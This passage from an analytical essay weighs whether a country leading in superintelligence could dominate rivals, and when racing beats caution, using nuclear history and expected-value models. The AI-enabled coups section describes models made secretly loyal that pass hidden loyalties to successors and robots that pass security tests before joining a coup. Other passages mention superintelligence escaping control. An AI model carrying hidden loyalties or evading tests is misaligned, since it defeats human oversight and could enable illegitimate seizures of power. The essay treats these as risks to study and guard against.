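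Trade complicates this, because countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. To prevent that, it would first need to produce more than half of the world's output, alone or with its allies. Together, they already do. A harder problem for the leader is that other countries copy technology. AI workers are most valuable in combination with factories, raw materials and manual labour, most of which are abroad. American companies would compete to sell AI labour to, say, German manufacturers, who would use it to build advanced robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to forbid sales that make Americans richer. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to keep its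 technology from spreading, and doubts whether the country would make that effort.

The economist Tobias Sytsma modelled the same contest for RAND, the American policy-research organisation. In Sytsma (2026), *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a leader and a follower differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Copying makes the gaps fade, but the gaps in quality and use also reinforce each other, because better AI gets more use and more use generates experience that improves the AI. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if the product of the two reinforcing effects exceeds the product of the two rates of fading. For example, if both gaps fade at 0.2 a year, the product of the reinforcing effects must exceed 0.04. The lead grows if each effect is 0.3, which gives a product of 0.09, but disappears if each is 0.1, which gives 0.01.

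Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of three months to two years. In about a fifth of them the follower was on course to catch up, and in about half the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within twenty years. A longer head start made 100-fold gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 per cent of the simulations with a 100-fold gap.

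These shares depend on Sytsma's assumptions, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. He drew the strength of AI's self-improvement evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, and any positive number counts as an intelligence explosion, so more than 60 per cent of the simulations assumed one from the start. He also assumed that the leader stays in control of its AI. The more useful finding is that even with an intelligence explosion, the 100-fold gap took about ten years to appear on average. A nuclear-armed rival seems unlikely to do nothing for that long.

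### The military case

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could win much sooner. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and that they could make decades of progress in military technology within a few years.

Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its troops had had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had roughly as many soldiers and tanks as Iraq, or fewer, though attackers normally want three to five times as many. But its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000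 people and over 3,000 tanks. His more recent example is Iran's attack on Israel with some 300 missiles and drones, where better defences stopped about 99 per cent of them.

He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He asks readers to imagine the military history of the twentieth century compressed into less than a decade. An army would go from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth and precision weapons. Robots would build the new weapons, and robot factories would build more robots, so the leader might soon have billions of drones.

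Aschenbrenner expects this advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers on land. Swarms of tiny drones could slip across the border and sabotage the enemy's nuclear forces, and factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he adds, a lead of only months might be enough, because the first superintelligent systems could disable a less advanced military by hacking it or threaten its leaders with a limited number of drones.

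The Gulf War comparison is good evidence that a 20-year lead in weapons is decisive against a country without nuclear weapons. Whether AI would produce such a lead is much less certain. If AI made progress ten times faster, a two-year lead would equal 20 years at the old pace, which is just enough. But the coalition had already built its more advanced weapons and trained with them, so the speed-up would have to apply to factories and armies as well as research. With a one-year lead, the speed-up would have to be at least twentyfold. The months-long version avoids this problem by relying on hacking, which needs few factories, but it then depends entirely on one kind of attack working against an enemy with strong reason to expect it.

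### Why nuclear deterrents could survive

The political scientist James Fearon addresses the nuclear part of this case in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), and he intends his argument to apply to superintelligence too. He argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of America's population, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have given it no noticeable power to make the Kim regime behave better.

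To undo nuclear deterrence, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons stores at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack in realistic conditions. The defender could add decoys or choose hiding places at random, which even a superintelligent AI couldn't predict. It could also move its missile submarines into a large lake such as Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow.

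An attacker who is very likely to destroy any given warhead may still be unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose a country keeps 200 warheads in separate places, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, there is still nearly a one in five chance that at least one survives, and one warhead can destroy a city. Fearon also doubts that even a superintelligent adviser could reliably estimate such odds for an attack that nobody has ever tried.

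Hacking looks cheaper, but a country can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks much more strictly than it does now, and an attack on communications would probably disable them only temporarily. Manoeuvring missiles and decoys make perfect defence extremely hard, and nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

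Fearon also expects new weapons to face the same delays that slow adoption elsewhere, since someone has to design the factories, settle disputes between departments and retrain the troops.

He allows some exceptions. An AI that could brainwash a country's leaders would defeat nearly any precaution, though he considers such powers fanciful. If one side could disable the other's military networks while protecting its own, it could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a time. The leading side might also seize territory that a nuclear-armed rival cares about but wouldn't risk its cities to defend. And most countries have no nuclear weapons, so his argument applies to them only if a nuclear-armed ally would risk its own cities to defend them.

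For a lead of months, Fearon's argument is more convincing than Aschenbrenner's. The defender's best countermeasures are mostly old and simple, while the attacker needs huge numbers of new devices to work perfectly the first time. It is harder to be confident about a lead of several years, with robot factories running. A lead that long would require the rival to go all those years without comparable AI.

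Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similarly cautious conclusion by asking how large a lead would have to be. If progress is gradual, with no single decisive threshold, a country with very advanced AI might dominate one using today's models but not one using a slightly older version of the same advanced AI. The leader might need to be at level 30 while its rival was at level 15. They don't consider this conclusive, and they lower the benefit of racing alone only modestly, from 4 to 3 in their illustrative payoffs, which makes it no better than both sides holding back.

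### How rivals catch up

A rival could catch up most quickly by stealing the model. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 would reliably keep out the best-resourced state attackers. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a danger. In 2024 he thought that China could easily infiltrate American laboratories, and that a spy could pass on the key training methods in an hour-long call.

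If the leader starts making progress ten times as fast as before, a stolen model falls behind by what used to be a year's progress in just over five weeks. But if the model can do AI research, the thief's research speeds up too and the lead stops growing, so one theft at the right moment could matter more than years of ordinary spying.

Rivals can also learn from what the leader sells. A developer can pay for access to a better model and train its own model on the answers, which is called *distillation*. Even an announcement can help rivals. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that improved its answers by thinking for longer. OpenAI published a graph of how performance rose with thinking time, and that alone made similar systems much easier to build. A leader could keep its best models to itself, but it would give up revenue it probably needs for chips.

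Developers of *open-weight* models let anyone download the weights, so rivals don't need to steal them. A country whose companies released their best models this way would have almost no exclusive lead. But the strongest open-weight models now tend to be Chinese, so open release does more to stop China from pulling ahead than to help it catch up.

Chips are a more durable advantage. A rival with a perfect copy of the leader's AI but a tenth of its computing power can run only about a tenth as many AI researchers. Sytsma estimates that a chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, and a data centre 15 months to five and a half years, so a rival that starts late can't close the gap in six months. Aschenbrenner expected China to overcome this obstacle, since it could make adequate chips with older equipment and had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade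 as the United States has in total.

The same delays slow the leader when it tries to turn better AI into tanks, power stations and exports. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes cases by what the AI improves. If it improves only software, the explosion will probably happen first in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. If it also improves chips and builds factories, countries with a strong industrial base, such as China, are more likely to be heavily involved, and power is spread more widely. A software-only explosion is therefore the most likely to produce a sudden, exclusive lead, but it also produces the least military hardware.

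### How far ahead the United States is

In 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index makes the race look much closer. In March, the best American model was 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one, after gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 points in earlier comparisons.

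The choice of test explains much of the difference. CAISI used questions it had kept private. Developers can train on public tests, or on very similar questions, and their models then score better than they would on unfamiliar work. Chinese models seem to lose more of their apparent strength on private tests.

The measured gap between two models also depends on the scale. When both answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores are close even if they differ widely on harder problems. CAISI scored DeepSeek's model at about 800 and the American frontier at about 1,260 on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so each equal step up the scale multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. On the usual chess scale, a 460-point gap means odds of winning of about 14 to 1. None of these numbers is the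 true size of the gap, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

Eight months is probably the better estimate of the lead, because it comes from tests that are harder to game and because the argument about dominance concerns time. But it compares publicly available models. The lead inside the laboratories could be longer or shorter, depending on what each side has not released. If both countries stay on their present paths, and AI makes research ten times faster once it reaches a certain level of ability, the United States would make nearly seven years' worth of progress at the old pace before China reached that level. If AI only doubled the speed of research, the United States would make 16 months' worth.

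### The American nuclear monopoly

The US monopoly on nuclear weapons is the one fairly good historical test of whether a large lead in a decisive weapon brings domination. It lasted from July 1945, when the United States tested the first nuclear weapon, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The United States showed at Hiroshima and Nagasaki that it was willing to use these weapons.

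The United States did not dominate the Soviet Union during its four-year monopoly on atomic weapons. In those years Moscow installed communist governments across most of Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. President Truman responded with an airlift and sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs.

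Part of the reason is that the lead was smaller than it looked. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty two years later, while the Soviet army was large enough to overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. Espionage also shortened the monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, passed its design to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Just before the test, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

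But Washington also chose not to use its lead. Although a few people called for a preventive war, the government never adopted the idea. By 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs to the Soviet Union's five or so, yet China, which had none, still entered the Korean War and fought the Americans to a stalemate.

Aschenbrenner draws a more encouraging lesson from nuclear history. He hopes a country with a clear lead in superintelligence could offer its rivals a deal, as the United States did when it helped other countries with peaceful nuclear power in return for limits on weapons. But the main treaty on those limits dates from 1968, when five countries had the bomb, and the Soviet Union helped negotiate it. The treaty is therefore better evidence of what rivals can agree on when none of them can win than of what a country with a monopoly can impose.

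The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons supports Aschenbrenner's view. AI may help to design better AI, whereas a bomb doesn't help anyone to design a better bomb, so an AI lead could grow over time instead of shrinking as the nuclear lead did. Superintelligence might also offer ways to disarm an enemy without killing millions of people, which a government would find much more tempting than a nuclear attack. Still, anyone who expects a lead of a few months to be decisive has to explain why four years of nuclear monopoly settled so little.

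A one in five chance that the first country to reach superintelligence would keep a decisive lead seems generous for a lead of months, though not absurd. In the earlier example with invented numbers, superintelligence is worth 10,000 to the winner if the lead lasts and 100 if it doesn't. A one in five chance of the lead lasting reduces the sceptical country's expected prize from 518.5 to 122.5, but more than four-fifths of that 122.5 still comes from the possibility of lasting dominance.

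## Comparing one's own win, a rival's win and a disaster

The stakes of an AI race depend on the values of one's own safe win, a rival's safe win and a disaster. The prize depends only on the first two. A government that wants to know what speed is worth therefore has to ask how much worse a rival's safe win is than its own, and how much better a rival's safe win is than a disaster.

As AI becomes more transformative, the value of one's own win rises. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Disasters also get worse, from costly accidents at level 1 to human extinction at level 4, and can hardly get worse after that. A rival's win is harder to value. Better cures and cheaper goods could reach the losers, but the winner would also have more power over them. The stakes therefore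 grow almost automatically with the power of AI, while the prize grows substantially only if the winner keeps the benefits to itself or uses its power against the loser.

### Life after a rival's win

Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner describes a dictator whose robotic police obey him perfectly and whose AI checks every citizen for dissent with nearly flawless lie detection. Coups and revolts would become impossible, and the dictatorship might never end. Aschenbrenner fears the Chinese Communist Party in particular, citing its detention of a million Uyghurs, its crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms and its mass surveillance.

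The losing country would also lose much of its sovereignty. It might keep its flag and its elections, but its government couldn't refuse a serious demand from a winner with a decisive strategic advantage. Amodei argues in his essay that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes that passage and objects that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it, since he doesn't explain what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. This is a fair objection to the idea that any Chinese lead would be a catastrophe, but it is much weaker against someone who has already established that the lead would be decisive, because the loser would then depend on the winner's goodwill.

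Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the Chinese leadership's intentions and that China might leave other countries alone if it won. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critique of Amodei, argues that permanent one-party rule inside China would threaten the United States only if China were also aggressive abroad. Aschenbrenner hopes an American winner would offer its rivals a deal, which, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, could include a promise not to interfere in their affairs. Beijing could offer the same terms. Even then, the losers would probably have to accept intrusive inspections and so give up some independence.

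Governments also change. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released more than a million prisoners within months. South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships for decades and are now democracies. These changes happened because rulers died, crowds protested or officials lost faith in the system, and superintelligence might keep such events from changing a government. History is therefore a good reason to expect a victorious dictatorship to soften after a level 3 win, but a poor reason to expect it after a level 4 win.

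Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and democracies can experiment and correct their mistakes. He doesn't pursue the implication that the worst thing about a Chinese victory would be its permanence. A permanent American victory would be better in other ways, but it could make American mistakes permanent too.

### The national interest and everyone's good

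A win can be excellent for one country and only slightly better for the world. The table uses invented values for three groups of people and each group's approximate share of the world's population.

| | Share of population | American win | Chinese win | Gap | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 4% | 100 | 20 | 80 | −1,000 |
| Chinese | 17% | 40 | 80 | −40 | −1,000 |
| Everyone else | 79% | 60 | 40 | 20 | −1,000 |
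| World average | 100% | 58 | 46 | 12 | −1,000 |

An American win is worth 80 more than a Chinese win to Americans, but only 12 more to the average person in the world. A disaster is equally bad for both. Someone who cares about everyone equally should therefore accept far less risk of disaster for the sake of an American win than someone who cares only about Americans.

The result depends heavily on the value Chinese people would get from a Chinese win. They would be the first to live under a permanent dictatorship, so perhaps their number should be 10 rather than 80. The gap for the average person then doubles to about 24. So the moral case for an American win depends less on what Americans would gain than on how bad a Chinese win would be for Chinese people and for the billions who live in neither country.

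### When the winner's own institutions fail

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that an American win would be a win for American democracy, as has been assumed so far. People who want to race assume that superintelligence could defeat any foreign army. If it could, it could also overpower the police, courts and army at home. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans that the United States had over other countries. Democracy would survive only if those few people chose to let it. Katzke and Futerman add that a race makes this concentration of power more likely, because the winner has to build the system quickly, in secret and without public input.

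American presidents have been able to order a nuclear attack for decades without becoming dictators, but nuclear weapons are nearly useless for governing a country. A ruler would get much more help from a police force that never disobeys. Ordinary armies could also overpower civilians, but often don't because soldiers won't fire on their neighbours.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine what would happen without that safeguard. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and they think a coup could happen even in an established democracy. A president could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to him. A chief executive could instruct the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors. Some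 generations later, the army could buy robots that passed every security test and then took part in a coup. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide a goal until they can act on it. A few insiders could also keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack the army's robots. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces did not intervene.

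Davidson and colleagues don't estimate how many leaders would want to do this, but they think countermeasures could make the danger very small. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Outsiders could audit models for hidden loyalties, and companies could share their strongest models with several independent bodies. Most of these measures take time or give more people access to the technology, which is a problem for a government trying to win a race in secret. A single national project might be faster than several competing companies, but Davidson and colleagues advise against one unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

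Some of the people who could gain most from such power share the worry. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", placing them after authoritarian governments. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has named two major risks, loss of control and too much power in the hands of one person or company.

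The danger of a coup reduces the value of one's own win. In the table, Americans value their own win at 100 and a Chinese win at 20. If an American dictatorship would also be worth 20 to them, and an American win has a 10 per cent chance of leading to one, the win is worth 92 on average and the prize falls from 80 to 72. If the secrecy and haste of a race raise the chance to 40 per cent, the prize falls to 48. A coup would probably reduce the value of a Chinese win by less, because China already concentrates power in one party. Davidson and colleagues warn that coup leaders in the leading country might go on to take control of the rest of the world and keep it indefinitely, which is what Americans fear from a Chinese win.

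### Ranking disaster against defeat

A disaster would also harm the country that caused it. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but that a superintelligence beyond human control "might itself become the hierarch". Katzke and Futerman point out that this danger follows from the case for racing, because a system strong enough to defeat every foreign army would be a mortal threat to its builder if the builder lost control of it.

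Some governments might still consider defeat as bad as extinction. Defensive realists in political science assume that states care most about their own survival, and a state at an enemy's mercy may consider its survival already lost. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which Washington is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If Washington holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If domination is as bad as extinction, Washington should build, because building carries the lower risk.

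Washington should instead hold back if defeat is only a tenth as bad as disaster and China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. The 20 per cent then consists of a 2 per cent chance of disaster and an 18 per cent chance of defeat, which together are as bad as a 3.8 per cent chance of disaster.

The American physicist Arthur Compton disagreed with the realists. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, he said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. Katzke and Futerman call this an extreme position, and their own case for cooperation doesn't rely on it. But for the people of a country, as opposed to its government, Compton was surely closer to the truth than the realists. Eastern Europeans lived under Soviet domination for four decades and then recovered their independence, which nobody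 can do after extinction. A rival's win could be as bad as extinction if it brought endless cruelty or mass murder, but not if it brought only a loss of sovereignty. Anyone who ranks the two equally therefore needs a reason to expect something like that cruelty or killing.

### How much a good outcome can be worth

One could also try to justify a large risk by assuming an enormously good outcome. The economist Charles Jones tested how far this works in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagined AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, and asked how long a society should keep using it. He made up the risk figure because nobody knows the real one.

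The answer depends on how much people value their lives compared with what they consume. Americans consume about $40,000 each per year, and estimates based on the risks people accept put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six years' consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer. The society should stop when the ratio reaches ten, because a 1 per cent chance of losing a year of life worth ten years' consumption then cancels out a 10 per cent rise in that year's consumption.

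How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The society then uses the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. The society stops after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, it should never start with either value of γ.

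Jones also considered a single gamble in which everyone either dies at once or gets the benefits of AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

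Infinite consumption is worth surprisingly little when γ is 2 or 3. If death is worth 0 and a year of life today is worth 6, then with γ at 2 even infinite consumption can raise the value of that year only to 7. Trading a certain 6 for a chance of 7 makes sense if the risk of death is below one in seven, or about 14 per cent. But ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would eventually produce half of the gain anyway, so the limit falls to 7.1 per cent. When γ is 1 or less, wellbeing has no ceiling and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable, a conclusion that Jones finds unappealing.

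A ceiling on value also limits how much of an enormous prize can come from wealth. Earlier, the sceptical country valued a level 4 win 10,000 times as much as a level 1 win. If a level 1 win is worth $25 a year to each citizen, a level 4 win is worth $250,000 a year, which is the entire value of a year of life. Wealth alone can't make the prize that large when γ is 2, because unlimited wealth adds only a sixth to the value of life today. Someone who accepts that figure must therefore believe that most of the prize comes from avoiding the harm of losing, and that losing is almost as bad as death.

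Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than wealth does because, in Jones's words, they are "in the same units" as extinction. His figures of 27 to 30 per cent may be too high, since each extra year of life, like extra wealth, could be worth less than the last. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many people think the risk of extinction is far worse, because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing.

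### Future generations

The best-known argument for giving great weight to those later lives is *Astronomical Waste* (2003), also by Bostrom. He estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion stars, and that each could support some ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling them then loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety before speed whenever the two conflict, because galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion years, a 1 per cent chance of losing everything would be as bad as a delay of ten million years. No realistic pause in AI development would last even a thousandth of that time.

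Bostrom's argument is a strong reason not to hurry merely to get wealth or cures sooner. Its implications for a rival's win are less clear. He defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and an unending tyranny might do the latter. A supporter of racing could therefore accept his whole argument and still hurry to prevent such a tyranny. But they would have to show that a rival's win would ruin the very long future, and a century of Chinese leadership followed by something better would hardly do that.

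Other people reject the premise that preventing future lives is a loss. On a *person-affecting* view, only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist anyway matters, so extinction is bad mainly because it kills people. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that someone with this view should care more about speed, since people alive today might die of old age before the benefits arrive. In 2026 he compared launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumed that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. He adds that the old, the sick and the poor have the most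 to gain from an early launch.

The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that this approach leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and that most people would refuse such a gamble if asked. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. A defender of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied in an online discussion of the paper that governments usually take an even narrower view, giving little weight to people in the distant future or even to living people in other countries. That is probably true, but it doesn't justify what governments do.

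The person-affecting view gives a much weaker reason to beat a rival than to build superintelligence soon. If a Chinese laboratory safely developed a cure for ageing, that cure could save an American's life just as well as an American one would. The centuries of extra life in Bostrom's calculation, and the doubled lifespans in Jones's, therefore add to the value of beating a rival only to the extent that the rival would withhold them if it won.

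## Choosing between speed and caution

Knowing what each outcome is worth doesn't settle whether to hurry, because hurrying changes how likely the outcomes are. A country that races is more likely to win and also more likely to cause a disaster. To compare the two effects, let p be the chance of winning if the race ends safely, and d the chance of disaster. W is the value of the country's own safe win, L the value of a rival's safe win and X the value of a disaster. The expected value of a policy is:

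(1 − d)[pW + (1 − p)L] + dX

The part in square brackets is the average value of a race that ends safely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that W is 100, L is 40 and X is 0. A cautious policy gives the country a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Racing raises these to 80 and 15 per cent.

Caution: 0.90 × [(0.6 × 100) + (0.4 × 40)] = 0.90 × 76 = 68.4

Racing: 0.85 × [(0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 40)] = 0.85 × 88 = 74.8

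Racing is better here, even though it makes disaster 1.5 times as likely. The two policies are equal when 88 × (1 − d) = 68.4, where d is the risk of disaster from racing, so racing stops being better when that risk exceeds about 22 per cent.

Suppose instead that a rival's win is worth 80, perhaps because the rival would share its cures and leave other countries alone. Caution is then worth 82.8 and racing 81.6, so caution is the better choice, and the break-even risk falls to about 14 per cent. The table shows these two cases and the two extremes.

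| Value of a rival's safe win | Caution | Racing | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as disaster) | 54.0 | 68.0 | 32.5% |
| 40 | 68.4 | 74.8 | 22% |
| 80 | 82.8 | 81.6 | 14% |
| 100 (as good as one's own win) | 90.0 | 85.0 | 10% |

Even a country that considers defeat as bad as extinction shouldn't race if racing carries a 35 per cent risk of disaster, and one that doesn't mind who wins shouldn't accept any extra risk.

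The overall chance of disaster, which people often quote in arguments about AI, doesn't by itself settle whether to race. The decision depends on the proportion by which racing reduces the chance of avoiding disaster. In the first example, racing is justified if it reduces that chance by no more than 14 per cent, such as from 90 to 78 per cent or from 50 to 43 per cent. A pessimist who expects a 50 per cent chance of disaster even with caution should therefore still race if racing raises it to no more than 57 per cent.

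### Multiplying the stakes

Multiplying W, L and X by the same number multiplies the value of both policies by that number, so it can't change which policy is better. Suppose someone who believes in superintelligence persuades the country that it has underestimated the value of every outcome by a factor of 1,000. W becomes 100,000, L becomes 40,000 and X stays at 0. Caution is now worth 68,400 and racing 74,800, so racing is still better, and the break-even risk is still 22 per cent. If a rival's win is worth 80 per cent as much as one's own, caution is worth 82,800 and racing 81,600, so caution is better, as it was before the increase.

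Multiplying the stakes does make ordinary costs matter less. Suppose racing also costs 10 in subsidies, new power stations and higher electricity bills. In the first example, that makes caution the better policy, by 68.4 to 64.8. When everything else is a thousand times larger, racing leads by 6,400 before the 10 is subtracted, so the 10 is negligible. This is largely why people who expect superintelligence consider the race so important and are impatient with complaints about money or inconvenience.

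But higher stakes make small losses negligible whichever policy causes them, and that includes the ordinary losses from caution. In the second example, caution leads by only 1.2, so racing would be better if caution also delayed useful products, at a loss of 3. After the multiplication, caution leads by 1,200, and the delayed products are a poor reason to hurry.

A similar rule applies to companies that repeatedly decide whether to continue. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose profits rise as their technology improves, until a disaster ends them for good. If its rival stood still, a firm should continue as long as the percentage growth in profits from better technology exceeds the risk of disaster over the same period. If profits would grow by 20 per cent a year, the firm should stop once the risk passes roughly 20 per cent a year, regardless of how large its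 profits are.

In practice, more transformative AI probably won't multiply all three values equally. In the two earlier examples with stakes of 1,100, a safe win is worth 100 and a disaster −1,000. If a rival's win is worth 40, the break-even risk is 11 per cent, and racing is worthwhile only if it adds no more than one percentage point to the danger. If a rival's win means permanent tyranny and is worth −900, the break-even risk is 30 per cent. The first country should therefore be cautious and the second should race, even though their stakes are identical.

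A large enough prize does not justify every risk either. If the value of the country's own win rises from 100 to a billion, while a rival's win stays at 40 and a disaster at 0, the break-even risk rises only to 32.5 per cent. Caution already offers three-quarters of racing's chance of winning, so a country that sacrifices too much safety lowers its overall chance of getting the prize. Bostrom found something similar when he calculated the best date to launch superintelligence. Making life afterwards 10,000 times better, instead of modestly better, hardly changed the date.

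### What speed changes

The choice between speed and caution depends on how much speed raises the chance of winning, how much it raises the chance of disaster, and whether a rival's win is closer in value to one's own win or to a disaster.

The example assumes that racing changes the winner one time in five, which is generous. The break-even risk in the first example falls from 22 to 17 per cent if racing changes the winner one time in ten, and to 13 per cent if it does so one time in twenty. A country that is far ahead or far behind has less to gain from speed than one in a close contest.

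The effect of speed on the chance of disaster is harder to estimate. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats 75 per cent as the top of a range that starts at 25 per cent. In the model, three-quarters of the risk falls in the last three months, when progress is fastest.

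In this model, slowing down by one month at full speed lowers the risk from 75 to about 73 per cent. A laboratory also has to cut its research sharply to gain much time. If it halves the share of its computing power that goes to research, the period lasts only 22 months instead of 18, because its stock of chips keeps growing.

Delay can also fail to reduce the danger, or even increase it. Gan divides the danger into two parts. One comes from training stronger systems whose properties nobody knows yet, and the other from having powerful systems in use. Going slowly gives researchers more time to learn, but it also prolongs exposure to existing systems. If researchers learned nothing in the extra time, the delay would only add to the danger. Bostrom lists several other ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would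 help. Work may move to less scrupulous developers. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A cautious policy therefore needs its own estimate of d, which may not be low.

If a lead wouldn't last, a rival's win is less bad, so the country should behave more like the one that values it at 80.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states with almost the same three outcomes. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from losing control of superintelligence can be greater than 1. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less harmful losing control needs to be before a state should pause, which matches the pattern in the table. In the model, the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two states are level, and moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence can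 make pausing more attractive.

They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of experts, and that pausing gives maximum safety. The second assumption matters a great deal, because in the first example caution would beat racing by 76 to 74.8 if it removed the whole risk of disaster. Few people think a pause of realistic length would remove all of that risk.

### The rival will race anyway

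The most common argument for speed is that holding back achieves nothing, because the rival will go ahead regardless. If that is true, much of the danger exists whatever the country does. Suppose that if both sides race, the country has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If it holds back alone, its chance of winning falls to 40 per cent, but the risk falls only to 17 per cent. With the values of the first example, racing is worth 60.8 and holding back is worth 53.1. Gan's model gives some support to this argument, because one laboratory's restraint achieves much less in it than a rule that binds all of them, since the others slow down only partly.

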